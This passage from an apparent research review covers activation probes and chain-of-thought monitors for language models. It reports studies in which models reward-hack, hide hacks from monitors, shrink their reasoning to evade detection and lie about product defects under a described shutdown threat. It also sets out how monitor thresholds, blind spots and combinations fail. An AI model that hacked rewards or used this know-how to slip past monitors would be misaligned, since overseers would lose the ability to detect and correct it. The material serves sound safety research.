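A retrained probe may also only be recognizing words, in which case a text classifier could do as well without access to the activations. Tsatsos checked for this by comparing the probes with classifiers trained on the text alone. On the prompts with deliberately misleading words, the probes' AUROC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than that of the best text classifier. On the separate set of prompts, the advantage was as small as 0.03 for one model, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the requests that sounded harmful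 but weren't.

Wong and colleagues show how narrowly a probe can fit its data. The scores of their specialized probe didn't drift when they repeated the three coding runs that had supplied its examples (95% CI −0.01 to 0.01), but drifted by −0.32 on new seeds (95% CI −0.36 to −0.27).

A new seed mainly changed the order of the problems, so training a probe on the right task and the right hack was not enough to prevent drift. Wong and colleagues conclude that preventing it requires a probe extremely specific to a run, and that repeating runs to get one is probably too expensive for most large models. The drift is a change in one probe's scores, so another probe fitted after the new runs might have recovered the signal. But that probe should be trained on data from the model it has to check, because data from a nearly identical run may not be close enough.

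How well a retrained probe works also depends on the behaviour it has to detect. According to Bottman and Oblomkov's summary of *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026), retrained probes could still separate hacked code from honest code after reinforcement learning if they had been trained on that kind of task, but retrained probes for deception in general did much worse. Developers can therefore expect more from retraining probes when they know what a model is doing wrong than when they are looking for problems they haven't thought of.

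Some methods can repair a probe without new labels. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) describes one by Duan, which runs the same unlabelled texts through the old and new models, learns to convert the new activations into the old ones, and then applies the original probe. It repaired all 111 failures it was tested on, where success meant recovering at least half of the lost AUROC or raising AUROC above 0.70. Those failures came from routine changes, such as fine-tuning or storing a model's weights with less precision. Such changes also alter the model's activations on ordinary text, so ordinary text is enough to learn the conversion.

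A change that appears only when the model misbehaves would leave no trace in its activations on ordinary text. *LLMs Learn to Evade Latent Monitors from Prior Feedback Alone* (2026) found that refitting monitors on ordinary activations raised their recall from 4% to only about 15%, while refitting them on confirmed examples of evasion raised it to almost 99%. But someone has to identify the evasion before a monitor can learn to recognize it. Hidden tests can do this for gamed code, but there may be no comparable check for a lie about the model's own intentions.

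Repeatedly retraining a monitor doesn't necessarily let it catch up with an attacker who adapts to each new version. Bailey and colleagues retrained a monitor on the activations that had fooled it, and after more than 70 rounds the attacker could still find new activations that fooled it. A probe that developers retrain once, after the model's training has finished, doesn't face this problem.

Successful training also leaves fewer examples of misbehaviour for training new probes. The harmfulness probes in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* were trained on 750 harmful answers and 750 harmless ones. If a model misbehaves in one answer out of 1,000 after training, developers would have to check about 750,000 answers to collect 750 bad ones. They can save effort by running old examples of misbehaviour through the new model, but a probe trained on those may miss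 forms of the behaviour that first appeared during training.

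## What stays readable in the written reasoning?

A chain of thought is easier to check than activations because anyone can read it without fitting a probe. It can be informative because the model uses it. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so when a calculation is too long for one step, it can write down intermediate results and use them as input for later steps. To find the largest prime factor of 1,001, it might write that 1,001 / 7 = 143 and then that 143 / 11 = 13. A monitor that reads those lines sees part of the computation behind the answer.

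Ordinary training, however, rewards only the answer. Anwar and colleagues argue that training shapes a chain of thought to help produce a high-scoring output, while a monitor uses it to detect misbehaviour. The reasoning helps the monitor only if the text that helps earn reward also reveals the misbehaviour. A function that returns 7 for an input of 28 and 5 for any other input takes no calculation to write, so a model can write it without mentioning it in its reasoning and earn the same reward.

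Training a model to reason more briefly, which saves computing costs, can remove information from its written reasoning. Anwar and colleagues trained gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to answer science questions with fewer tokens. A language-model judge rated how complete and how legible each chain of thought was, on a scale from 0 to 4. The average combined rating fell from 3.79 to 3.48 over 200 updates, although the training involved no monitor and no incentive to hide anything.

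### A penalty that reached the reasoning by accident

In October 2026, Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally covered the model's written reasoning. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the run as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning. The run was small and didn't contribute to any production model.

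Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer reached the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty probably caused the change.

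Counting suspicious words alone would have suggested that hacking had fallen by more than half, when it had probably increased. But the model still mentioned 63.6% of its hacks at the end, down from 88.8% at the start. If the number of hacks rose by 26%, as the solutions suggest, hacks the model didn't mention became about four times as common, while those it did mention fell by only about 10%. With a monitor that could recognize hacks described in unfamiliar words, detections would have fallen much less than the word count did.

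### Hacks that no monitor had penalized

Keeping monitors out of the reward doesn't guarantee readable reasoning either. Yan and Hewitt compared models trained with a flawed reward to controls trained with a correct one, and both rewards depended only on the output. They used two open-weight models from OpenAI and one from NVIDIA, each on three tasks.

In the length task, the prompt sets a limit of between 909 and 1,472 words, depending on the model, and the flawed reward goes only to answers that exceed it. In the judging task, the model divides a preference score between two responses that people had liked equally. The flawed reward is highest when the model gives 0.9 to the response that the prompt identifies as written by Google's Gemini. In the coding task, the flawed reward goes to programs that pass at least one of ten tests but not all.

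By the end of training, the models hacked in at least 93% of their answers on the length and judging tasks and at least 59% on the coding task. The monitor, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, flagged only 18% of the hacks on average. In the length task, models reasoned about staying within the word limit and then wrote up to three times the limit. In some coding runs, the reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code".

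Yan and Hewitt's explanation is that models mainly reason about what the prompt asks for, even while they learn to do what the reward favours. The prompt and the reward don't have to conflict directly for this to happen. When they removed the word limit from the prompt, the monitor's average score on g-mean², which corrects for the control's behaviour, barely changed (0.21 with the limit and 0.19 without).

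### Did the text lose the evidence?

The monitor had a recall of 18%, but it answered only yes or no, so its results can't show whether it would have ranked hacked answers above honest ones. Replacing a weaker monitor, GPT-4.1 mini, with GPT-5.6 Luna raised g-mean² by only 0.09 on average, which might suggest there was little left to detect.

Another of Yan and Hewitt's experiments suggests otherwise. They gave the hacking models' reasoning to the original model, which had never been trained on the task, and let it write the answer. If the original model then hacks, the reasoning must contain something that leads to hacking, whether or not a monitor notices it. These are averages over the three models:

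| Task | Trained model's hack rate | Original model's hack rate with the same reasoning | Weaker monitor's g-mean² | Stronger monitor's g-mean² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 100% | 90% | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Judging | 98% | 82% | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Coding | 62% | 30% | 0.10 | 0.16 |

In the length task, most of the evidence seems to have survived. Yan and Hewitt set each limit so that about 90% of the original model's responses would fall within it. When they gave the original model the trained model's reasoning, 90% of its answers exceeded the limit. The reasoning often listed many topics to cover, and the stronger monitor caught more of these cases. A monitor that estimated the answer's length might have caught even more, because the clue was in the list of topics, while the stated intention was innocent. Measuring how specific this clue is to hacking would also require giving the original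 model the control's reasoning.

In the judging task, by contrast, the reasoning often ended with the scores, which the original model simply copied. A monitor could see the verdict but not the bias behind it, and a single verdict in favour of Gemini looks like an honest opinion. Many verdicts together would reveal more, because a judge that favoured each side equally often would choose Gemini ten times in a row only about once in a thousand tries. Such a streak might also mean that Gemini's responses were better, which an operator could check by swapping the names and asking again.

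Training is most likely to have removed useful evidence from the reasoning in the coding task. When the reasoning included a draft of the program, the stronger monitor could look for faults in it, but reasoning that says only "Output code" gives a monitor nothing to check. Some training runs produced drafts and others didn't, even when they differed only in their random seed, so the spread in scores for the two OpenAI models was about as large as their average scores. A nearly empty chain of thought could still be a warning sign if honest models keep writing full drafts, but the monitor would need to know what honest models' reasoning normally looks like.

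### Concealment on new tasks

Models that learn to hide hacks on some tasks can also hide them on tasks they weren't trained on. In *Chain-of-thought obfuscation learned from output supervision can generalise to unseen tasks* (2026), Hadida and colleagues penalized small models for mentioning a hack in the summary that followed their reasoning. The models also stopped mentioning hacks in the reasoning itself, which carried no penalty, even on some tasks that were not part of the training. One likely reason is that the same network writes both, so a habit learned in one can spread to the other. The hacks were also easy to leave out because they required no written reasoning.

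A model may learn to disguise its reasoning even without a penalty. Anwar and colleagues reproduced an experiment in which Haskins and colleagues (2026) trained gpt-oss-120b on invented documents. The documents first taught the model to conceal product defects from customers, then described a monitor that reads its reasoning and a threat to shut the model down if the monitor detected any concealment. None of the documents contained an example of disguised reasoning. After training, the model denied a defect in 55.6% of conversations about defective products, and a monitor that read its reasoning caught only 39.5% of these lies.

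### Rewarding informative reasoning

Anwar and colleagues tried to restore the lost signal by training models to write reasoning that predicts their output. They used mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Here it measures how much the chain of thought helps to predict the output, beyond what the prompt already does. The model writes several chains of thought for the same prompt, each followed by an output, and each pair earns this reward:

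reward = (1/L) × [log p(o | x, z) − log(average of p(o | x, zₖ))]

Here x is the prompt, z the chain of thought, o the output and L the output's length in tokens. The first probability is the model's chance of writing o after z. The average covers all the chains of thought for that prompt, including z.

Suppose a model writes four chains of thought for the prime factor problem. In one, it plans to return 7 for 28 and 5 otherwise, and it then writes a program that does this. If the model had an 80% chance of writing that program after this plan and almost no chance after the other three chains, the average would be about 20%. The reward would be log(80/20), or 1.39, divided by the program's length. If all four chains had been equally vague, the program would have been equally likely after each one and the reward would have been zero.

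The training concentrates on the least informative reasoning by capping the reward at the 75th percentile of each group, so chains that are already informative get no extra reward for becoming more so. It uses no labels or monitor scores, so it doesn't teach the model to evade any particular monitor.

The reward could still encourage a private code. If the model always wrote "let me be careful" before gaming a test and "let me check" before solving a problem honestly, the reasoning would predict the output perfectly, but a monitor wouldn't understand the code. To discourage this, Anwar and colleagues penalize changes in the outputs that follow any given chain of thought. They measure these changes with the χ² divergence, which is calculated by squaring the difference between each possible output's new and old probabilities, dividing by the old probability, and adding up the results.

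In the main coding experiment, the budget for this divergence was 0.4. For a single chain of thought, that would let gamed code rise from 10% of outputs to at most 29%, or from 1% to about 7%. The divergence is measured from the model as it was when recovery training began, so the penalty also preserves any misleading link between reasoning and output that the model had already learned. A model with such a link mostly has to write different reasoning to improve.

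The experiment began with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, which Anwar and colleagues had trained to pass visible tests while evading a monitor of its reasoning. They then applied the new training and tested the model on 192 fresh programming problems, with the same monitor:

| Model | Hacked | Correct | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before recovery | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
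| Recovery with the constraint | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| Recovery without the constraint | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |

Recall and the false positive rate are both highest without the constraint. Subtracting the false positive rate from recall gives a gap of 33.5 percentage points with the constraint and 34.4 without it. By that measure, this monitor could distinguish hacks almost equally well in both versions. The constrained version is more useful because an operator could tolerate its false positives and the model still writes working programs.

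The low hack rate without the constraint is also misleading, because a program that fails the visible tests doesn't count as a hack. Only 31% of the programs in the last row were either hacked or correct, so the other 69% failed the visible tests. With the constraint, 25% failed them, compared with under 3% before recovery. Some of the apparent improvement in honesty therefore came from programs failing the visible tests.

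### Was the behaviour revealed or replaced?

In the coding experiment, revelation and replacement both seem to have raised recall, but behaviour also changed a lot. Before recovery, 863 of every 1,000 programs were hacked, and the monitor missed 852 of those. After recovery with the constraint, 266 were hacked and the monitor missed 170. If recall had stayed at 1.4%, the drop in hacking alone would have reduced the number missed to about 263.

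Removing well-hidden hacks can't fully explain the rest, though. The monitor caught 12 hacks per 1,000 programs before recovery and 96 afterwards. Removing hidden hacks alone would have raised recall without increasing the number caught. The model must have written revealing reasoning for some hacks that it would previously have hidden, or committed new ones openly.

To find out what had changed the behaviour, Anwar and colleagues had one version of the model write the reasoning and the other write the program. The new version wrote correct programs only 10.8% of the time when given the old version's reasoning. The old version wrote them 47.6% of the time when given the new version's reasoning, almost as often as the new version did with its own (48.2%). The old version could already write correct code, and changing the reasoning was enough to make it do so. The reasoning was therefore closely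 tied to what the model did, even when the monitor did not flag it.

The model that lied about product defects showed a similar mixture. After recovery with the constraint, its denials fell from 55.6% to 24.5% of the relevant conversations, and the monitor caught 93.1% of the remaining lies. Undetected lies fell from about a third of these conversations to under 2%. After recovery without the constraint, the model stopped denying defects, so the monitor's recall could not be measured.

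A test on harmful requests gives better evidence that reasoning can become more revealing without a change in behaviour. Anwar and colleagues applied their training to a small reasoning model that had not learned to hide anything. Monitors then read the beginning of each chain of thought and predicted whether the response would be safe. On one set of requests, SORRY-Bench, the model's rate of unsafe responses hardly changed (21.9% before and 22.8% after), but the balanced accuracy of two text monitors rose from 61% to 66% and from 65% to 70%. A probe on the activations improved from 69% to 74%. These gains are modest, but a drop in unsafe responses can't explain them.

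### Describing the reward to the model

Yan and Hewitt used a different method, which they call reward description training. It starts after a model has learned to hack. They collect its answers from throughout training, together with the rewards, and select the five problems on which the rewards varied most. A language model reads these answers and proposes eight descriptions of what the reward seems to favour. The researchers keep the description that most increases an untrained model's reward when added to the prompt.

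They then train a fresh model on the same flawed reward. For half of its attempts at each problem, the prompt includes the description, and the model tends to discuss it in its reasoning. The researchers compute the training update for these attempts as if the description had not been in the prompt, so the model learns to bring up the rewarded behaviour by itself. In early experiments, they included the description every time. Nearly every chain of thought then mentioned it, whether or not the attempt succeeded, so the rewards gave no basis for reinforcing the mentions.

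The method raised the monitor's average recall from 18% to 85%. The models still hacked in 79% of their answers, down from 87%, and most of that drop came from one model on the length task. Most of the gain therefore came from the models revealing more in their reasoning. In the coding task, for example, one model wrote that it needed to "produce buggy solution".

False alarms also increased, including on the control models. In the judging task, the correct reward favours a tie because people had liked both responses equally, but the method described this as a preference for ties regardless of quality. When the control model repeated this description in its reasoning, the monitor flagged it, although the model was doing what its developers intended.

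It is also unclear how much the monitor adds once this method has worked. A developer who reads in one of the generated descriptions that the coding reward is "effectively inverted relative to the stated intent" can correct the reward without training a second model or monitoring its reasoning. The method would be more valuable if models trained this way also disclosed more of the hacks that no description had mentioned, but Yan and Hewitt tested only the hacks that the models had been trained to describe.

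### Tasks that need written reasoning

A signal is most likely to last when a model can't misbehave without writing down the steps. In *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons and colleagues argue that many of the most serious harms would require such written reasoning. When they made a harmful task hard enough to require it, models exposed what they were doing. The models could learn to hide it only with substantial help, such as detailed strategies written by people or repeated optimization against the monitor. Guan and colleagues also found that longer chains of thought are generally easier to monitor.

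A developer who trains a model against a monitor applies repeated optimization. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) also disputes that monitoring will work whenever a model needs written reasoning to do a task. The reasoning it needs for the task may not expose its misbehaviour. For example, a model may have to work through an algorithm to write a program, but it needs very little extra reasoning to deliberately leave out a case.

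Some researchers look for reassurance in models' poor control over their written reasoning. Anwar and colleagues gave gpt-oss-120b instructions about how to write its chain of thought, and it complied only about 3% of the time. Their recovery training didn't meaningfully increase this control after they adjusted for the length of the reasoning. But Cheng points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has much stronger control, which nobody knew when Google released it because the test didn't exist yet. Poor control also offers only limited protection against a model learning to evade a monitor during training. The same gpt-oss-120b was one of the three models whose hacks mostly escaped Yan and Hewitt's monitor.

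Researchers can measure how much a model's answer depends on its written reasoning. Anwar and colleagues cut chains of thought off at different points, let the model continue from each, and looked for passages that changed the probability of the final answer by at least 10 percentage points. On difficult science questions, only 42% of gpt-oss-120b's chains of thought contained such a passage. The method can miss reasoning whose influence builds up gradually, so the other 58% may also have affected the answer. Still, the model may often need little written reasoning to answer questions that people find difficult. The argument from necessity therefore has to be tested separately for each model and each kind of misbehaviour, and tested again as models learn to do more within a single step.

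## Does moving the threshold bring detections back?

The simplest repair for a monitor that has stopped raising flags is to change its threshold. This can work only if bad and harmless cases still get different scores, as they clearly did in an experiment by Bottman and Oblomkov.

Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, was trained on logic puzzles with reinforcement learning. Each puzzle lists some facts and rules and asks whether a statement follows from them. The answer "derivable" earned a reward even without a proof. The answer "underivable" earned one only if the model also listed everything that does follow and a checker accepted the list. In six of the ten runs discussed here, a random draw replaced the checker. In all ten runs, the model ended up answering "derivable" to nearly everything and identified at most 1% of the underivable statements.

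Before this training, Bottman and Oblomkov had fitted a linear probe to tell the two kinds of puzzle apart. A score above 0 meant "derivable", and the probe was right 99% of the time. It could serve as a lie detector by flagging any "derivable" answer to a puzzle that scores below 0. After training, underivable puzzles averaged between +2 and +13, depending on the run, so most were on the wrong side of the threshold. But derivable puzzles averaged between +22 and +27, so the probe still ranked the two groups well. Six runs on puzzles with longer proofs showed a similar pattern:

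| Runs in which honesty collapsed | Frozen probe's accuracy at the old threshold | Frozen probe's AUROC | Retrained probe's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten, with two-level proofs | 50.8–72.5% | 0.92–0.99 | 97.5–98.8% |
| Six, with three-level proofs | 50.8–65.8% | 0.90–0.95 | 88.3–90.4% |

Guessing would give about 50%. At the old threshold, the probe in the first row would have caught between 2% and 45% of the false claims.

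The reward did not use any monitor, so the scores moved as a side effect of learning to bluff. One plausible reason is that the probe reads the activations at the end of the prompt, just before the answer. The original model answered about 99% of the underivable puzzles correctly, so the probe could hardly learn to distinguish the truth from what the model was about to say. When the answers changed, the scores may have changed partly because of them.

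Bottman and Oblomkov don't report the accuracy at a new threshold, but it can be estimated from the AUROCs. If both groups' scores follow normal curves with the same spread, the best new threshold would be right about 84% of the time in the two-level run with the lowest AUROC, and about 94% in those with the highest. That would recover most of the lost accuracy, though a retrained probe does better.

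### Choosing a new threshold

To move the threshold, an operator collects outputs from the trained model, labels them with a ground-truth check and decides what false positive rate is acceptable. Suppose higher scores are more suspicious, the operator has 1,000 harmless outputs, and the acceptable rate is 5%. The operator then sets the new threshold just below the 50 highest harmless scores. Because the threshold depends on so few outputs, the true false positive rate could easily be anywhere from 3.6% to 6.4%.

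Resetting the threshold to restore the intended false positive rate needs no bad examples, so an operator can do it without knowing whether the monitor still catches anything. Measuring recall does need bad examples, and with 50 of them, a measured recall of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Still, choosing a single threshold takes far fewer labels than fitting a new probe with thousands of weights.

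Setting the threshold without labels is risky. If 10% of all outputs are bad and the operator flags only the top 5%, the monitor must miss at least half of the bad ones, however well it ranks them.

The cost in false alarms depends on how much the two groups' scores overlap. Wong and colleagues tried three thresholds for the deception probe in their coding task. They measured these rates on answers from models that had not trained against any monitor:

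| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 13% | 0.8% |
| 0.48 | 51% | 9.6% |
| 0.29 | 88% | 39.7% |

They had aimed for false positive rates of 1%, 5% and 10% but not calibrated the thresholds on coding answers. The lowest threshold produced four times as many false alarms as intended, which is a good reason to calibrate on the task the monitor will check.

When scores are close together, a small change in the threshold can reclassify many of them. In the medical task, lowering the probe's threshold from 0.98 to 0.93 raised recall from 18% to 75% but also raised the false positive rate from 10% to 48%.

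A language-model judge offers fewer thresholds to choose from because it gives whole-number scores, and no threshold can separate answers that have the same score. On the coding task, one of the judges that Wong and colleagues tested gave its top score to 11% of harmless answers, so no threshold could achieve a false positive rate of 5%. On the biography task, another judge gave its top score to 25% of harmless answers, though that test included only 93 answers.

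### Lower thresholds during training

In the coding task, Wong and colleagues trained models against monitors with different thresholds. Penalties with low recall did nothing to stop the hacking, while lower thresholds generally suppressed it better.

A simple calculation shows how much a monitor has to achieve. Suppose a flag costs as much as a correct program earns. A hack that passes then earns a share of that reward equal to 1 − recall, on average. An honest attempt earns the share of problems the model can solve, minus the false positive rate. Honesty pays better only if:

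recall − false positive rate > 1 − share of problems solved

Wong and colleagues do the same calculation for a monitor with 90% recall and 10% false positives. When hacking took hold, the models could solve about 35% of the problems honestly. A hack would earn 0.8 points on average and an honest attempt about 1.25, including half a point for code that compiles. By the formula, honesty earns more only if recall exceeds the false positive rate by more than 65 percentage points. The deception probe's three thresholds give gaps of 12, 41 and 48 points, so none of them is enough. The calculation is only a rough guide, because it ignores how rarely a model tries a hack early on and how its hacks change. In at least one run with the lowest threshold, hacking never took hold.

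The gap can't exceed the total variation distance (TV) between hacked and honest answers, so no threshold will work if the material the monitor sees differs too little between the two. Easier problems reduce the gap required. If the model can solve 49% of them, a gap of 51 points is enough.

Lower thresholds also contributed to the improvements in the medical and biography tasks. In the medical task, Wong and colleagues changed both the monitoring and the problems, and each change added to the effect. In the biography task, the judge needed both a lower threshold and a more capable model. The new threshold raised the biography probe's recall only from 62% to 68%.

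False alarms during training can have surprisingly little effect on a model's performance. The medical probe flagged almost half of all harmless answers in testing, and training dropped the answers it flagged, yet the final model's medical performance was only 1.2 percentage points lower than without a monitor. In deployment, a similar false alarm rate would make a monitor useless, because it would block about half of all good answers to real patients.

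Wong and colleagues chose these thresholds before training began. Their results support starting with a low threshold, but they don't show that lowering one later would restore detection of hacks after the model has learned to evade the monitor. Training with a low threshold can also weaken the monitor, as in the run where the probe lost almost half its recall even though the model never took up hacking.

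### Training against each new threshold

In that run, Wong and colleagues expected the activations to stop drifting once almost no answers scored above the threshold, because there were no more penalties to avoid. With a fixed penalty per flag, scoring far below the threshold has no advantage over scoring just below it, so scores may cluster just below it. A penalty proportional to the score keeps shrinking as the score falls, even below the threshold.

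If every bad case scores just below the threshold, the AUROC is one minus the false positive rate. For example, a threshold with a 1% false positive rate has 99% of harmless cases below it, and almost all of those score lower than the bad cases. Lowering the threshold slightly would catch every bad case and add very few false alarms.

If the model then trains against the new threshold, the bad scores fall again and move closer to the harmless ones. The first adjustment adds few false positives, but repeated adjustments shrink the difference in scores that the monitor relies on. When the threshold reaches a 20% false positive rate, the AUROC has fallen to 0.80. These figures come from an idealized calculation in which the bad scores pile up just below the threshold. Wong and colleagues did not test a sequence of falling thresholds.

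The theory of strategic classification deals with a similar problem, in which people change their data to get a favourable decision, such as applicants who retake an exam until they reach the required mark. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) gives an example in which applicants have scores from 1 to 100 and those with at least 50 are qualified. Each extra point costs an applicant a third of what admission is worth, so nobody will add three or more. With a threshold of 50, unqualified applicants at 48 and 49 would raise their scores to 50 and be admitted. With a threshold of 52, only applicants at 50 and 51 would raise their scores to pass, and the decisions are perfectly accurate again.

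Everyone who started at 50, 51 or 52 now has a score of exactly 52, the expected pile-up. For a monitor the direction is reversed, because a bad output escapes detection by scoring low. The new threshold works because gaming has a known and limited range. For a language model, that range would depend on how far evasion can lower a score before it loses more reward than it saves. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) finds that people close to a threshold tend to choose gaming, which is easier but might fail, over real improvement, which is harder but certain to work. An output that scores slightly above a monitor's threshold likewise needs only a small change to escape detection.

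### Testing for a pile-up

An operator could look for a pile-up directly by counting the outputs in two narrow bands of equal width, one on each side of the threshold. If the threshold has no influence, the counts should be similar, apart from the slope of the distribution. Suppose earlier data suggest that 55% of the outputs in the two bands should fall in the lower one. If 70 out of 100 do, the probability of a result at least that lopsided arising by chance is roughly one in 600. Economists use similar tests to check whether people have manipulated the figures that decide who gets a benefit.

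The test needs no labels, so it would be an easy warning sign to check. But it is still only a proposal for language models, and it could raise false alarms or miss real problems. A pile-up shows only that scores have responded to the threshold, and the outputs may be harmless. In the run where the model never started hacking, the pressure acted entirely on harmless answers.

Evasion can also leave no pile-up of scores near the threshold. Wong and colleagues found that models first turned to hacks that the probe had always scored low, and those scores could be well below the threshold. In Bottman and Oblomkov's experiment, most underivable puzzles moved far past the threshold, which had no role in the training. The test also needs finely graded scores. Judges that score in whole numbers produce clusters even without evasion, so an operator would have to compare those clusters with the ones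 from a model trained without the monitor.

### Random thresholds

If outputs settle just below a fixed threshold, making the threshold unpredictable might prevent this. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2016) studies a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker chooses among attacks with different rewards and incurs a fixed penalty if the defender detects the attack. The defender incurs a penalty for false alarms. In most cases no fixed choice is stable, because the attacker would move just below a known threshold and the defender would then want to lower it.

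The game reaches equilibrium when the defender draws the threshold at random from a particular range. The attacker also randomizes, mostly imitating normal behaviour but using only the patterns with the highest rewards. Within the range, detection becomes more likely as the reward grows. For instance, if the attacker loses 10 units when detected, an attack worth one unit more must carry a risk of detection 10 percentage points higher. If the risk rose by less, the attacker would always prefer the larger attack.

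In Dritsoula and colleagues' game, a detected attacker keeps the reward but also takes a penalty. They point out that this doesn't fit a spam filter, which stops the message from arriving. The game does resemble training with a penalty, where a hack earns its reward and a flag subtracts from it. But their thresholds apply to how rewarding an attack is, while a monitor's threshold applies to how suspicious an output looks. They also assume that both sides know all the payoffs and play only once.

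Braverman and Garg show that randomness can help even when everyone knows the rule. Suppose half the applicants are unqualified and score 1, the other half are qualified and score 2, and raising a score from 1 to 2 costs half of what admission is worth. Any fixed threshold admits everyone or no one, so only 50% of its decisions are correct. If the institution instead admits every applicant with a 2 and half of those with a 1, raising a score gains an applicant no more than it costs. Nobody does it, and 75% of the decisions are correct.

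But once nobody is gaming the system, the institution can see who is qualified and is tempted to admit only those with a 2. Applicants who expect this will start gaming again. Braverman and Garg prove that, in their model, this problem affects any randomized rule that is more accurate than the best fixed one, so the institution has to commit to randomizing. In training, that commitment could be easy to keep because a program can draw the threshold automatically. Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, also find that the best randomized rule is at least as accurate as the best fixed one, and sometimes more accurate.

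These theorems are about simplified games and may not carry over to reinforcement learning, where the model faces a random threshold thousands of times. Suppose a monitor scores answers from 0 to 10 and each answer gets a new threshold drawn evenly between 3 and 7. An answer that scores 6 then gets a penalty 75% of the time, and one that scores 4 gets a penalty 25% of the time. On average, this is the same as a proportional penalty between 3 and 7. The model no longer has a reason to cluster its answers at any one score, but the risks of a proportional penalty return. It can teach evasion or, if it is strong, make the answers useless.

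A random threshold also doesn't fix the monitor's blind spots, since a hack that scores 2 escapes detection whichever threshold is drawn. Wong and colleagues tested a different kind of randomness by simulating monitors that used the correct labels but flipped some of them at random. Simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy suppressed hacking at least as well as real monitors of the same or higher accuracy, presumably because their mistakes had no pattern for a model to exploit. This is evidence that unpredictable errors help, but a random threshold doesn't produce them, and simulating these monitors requires the correct labels, which would make a monitor unnecessary.

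### Secret thresholds

Keeping a threshold secret to prevent gaming can lead to more mistakes than making it public. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies applicants who arrive one after another and can't see the current rule. They respond to an average of past rules, giving more weight to recent ones. If each earlier rule counts γ times as much as the one after it, the worst-case number of mistakes can be 1/(1 − γ) times as high as with a public rule, or ten times as high when γ is 0.9.

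Part of the problem is that secrecy makes behaviour harder to interpret. Applicants who know the rule don't change their data when it can't help them, but those who are guessing might, so the institution learns less from what it sees. Shao and colleagues prove these results for rules without randomness, and for cases where some fixed rule would make no mistakes.

*On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (Hutton, Melrod and Shao, 2026) adds randomness to a similar setting. Randomized methods can give a better guarantee than any known deterministic method over a short series of applicants, but over a long series they can't beat the limit that already applies to deterministic methods. The paper also builds on an earlier finding that an institution does better if it announces each randomly drawn rule before the applicant responds. If it keeps the draw secret, its extra mistakes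 compared with the best fixed rule may keep growing in proportion to the number of applicants.

The apparent conflict with Braverman and Garg, whose applicants know the odds but not the draw, comes from a difference in what the institution knows. Theirs already knows how scores relate to qualifications and how hard gaming is, while the one in Hutton and colleagues' model has to learn a good rule from applicants chosen to cause mistakes. Announcing the draw helps it learn, because it can occasionally declare that it will accept everyone. Applicants then have no reason to change their data, and the institution sees them as they really are.

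That method wouldn't transfer easily to a language model. Switching off the penalty for one training step would not undo the evasion the model had already learned. The model also never sees the threshold. It learns from the penalties, so a threshold that affects the reward can shape the model's behaviour even if the developers never publish it.

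## Do several monitors together lose less?

Suppose each of five monitors catches 40% of bad cases, and an operator acts if any of them flags a case. If the monitors miss cases independently, all five miss 0.6⁵, or about 8%, of bad cases, so together they catch about 92%. If they all miss the same cases, together they catch only 40%, the same as one monitor alone. Adding monitors can also raise the number of false alarms. If each has a 1% false positive rate and their errors are independent, at least one of the five will flag 4.9% of harmless cases.

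Real monitors usually share some blind spots. Suppose 20% of bad cases get past every monitor, and each monitor independently catches half of the rest. Each monitor then has a recall of 40%. Five together catch 77.5%, and adding more can't raise recall above 80%. Going from five monitors to 20 raises recall by only 2.5 percentage points, but if each has an independent 1% false positive rate, the combined false positive rate rises from 4.9% to 18%.

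Independent monitors could help a lot in training. By the earlier calculation, honesty earns more reward than gaming only if the gap between recall and the false positive rate exceeds the share of problems that the model can't solve. One of these monitors has a gap of 39 points, so the model would have to solve more than 61% of its problems honestly. With five independent monitors, the gap is 87 points and that threshold falls to 13%.

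### Ways to combine scores

If the five suspicion scores share a scale, acting on any flag is the same as comparing the highest score with a threshold. Researchers often call this the worst-case rule. An operator could instead average the scores, or rotate the monitors so that each answer goes to only one of them.

The best rule depends on how the monitors fail. In this example, scores follow normal curves, a working monitor has 40% recall at 1% false positives, and the thresholds give every rule an overall false positive rate of 4.9%. The table shows recall:

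| Rule | All five work, with independent errors | One works, four only guess | All five give identical scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any flag | 92% | 42% | 66% |
| Average | over 99% | 23% | 66% |
| Rotation | 66% | 17% | 66% |

Averaging the monitors' scores works best when every monitor detects some weak evidence, because the evidence adds up and the errors partly cancel. It works badly when training has defeated four of five monitors, because their noise obscures the signal from the fifth. Acting whenever any monitor raises a flag preserves more of what the fifth detects. When the monitors are identical, the combined score is no better than a single monitor with a lower threshold.

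Rotation takes the least compute of these rules, since only one monitor has to run on each answer. But in training, a hack that fools four monitors out of five would be penalised only a fifth of the time, while the any-flag rule would penalise it every time. Wehner and Fritz rotated ten probes in their fine-tuning runs, but the penalty hardly changed the model's behaviour, so those runs are weak evidence on whether rotation prevents evasion.

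### How often do judges fail together?

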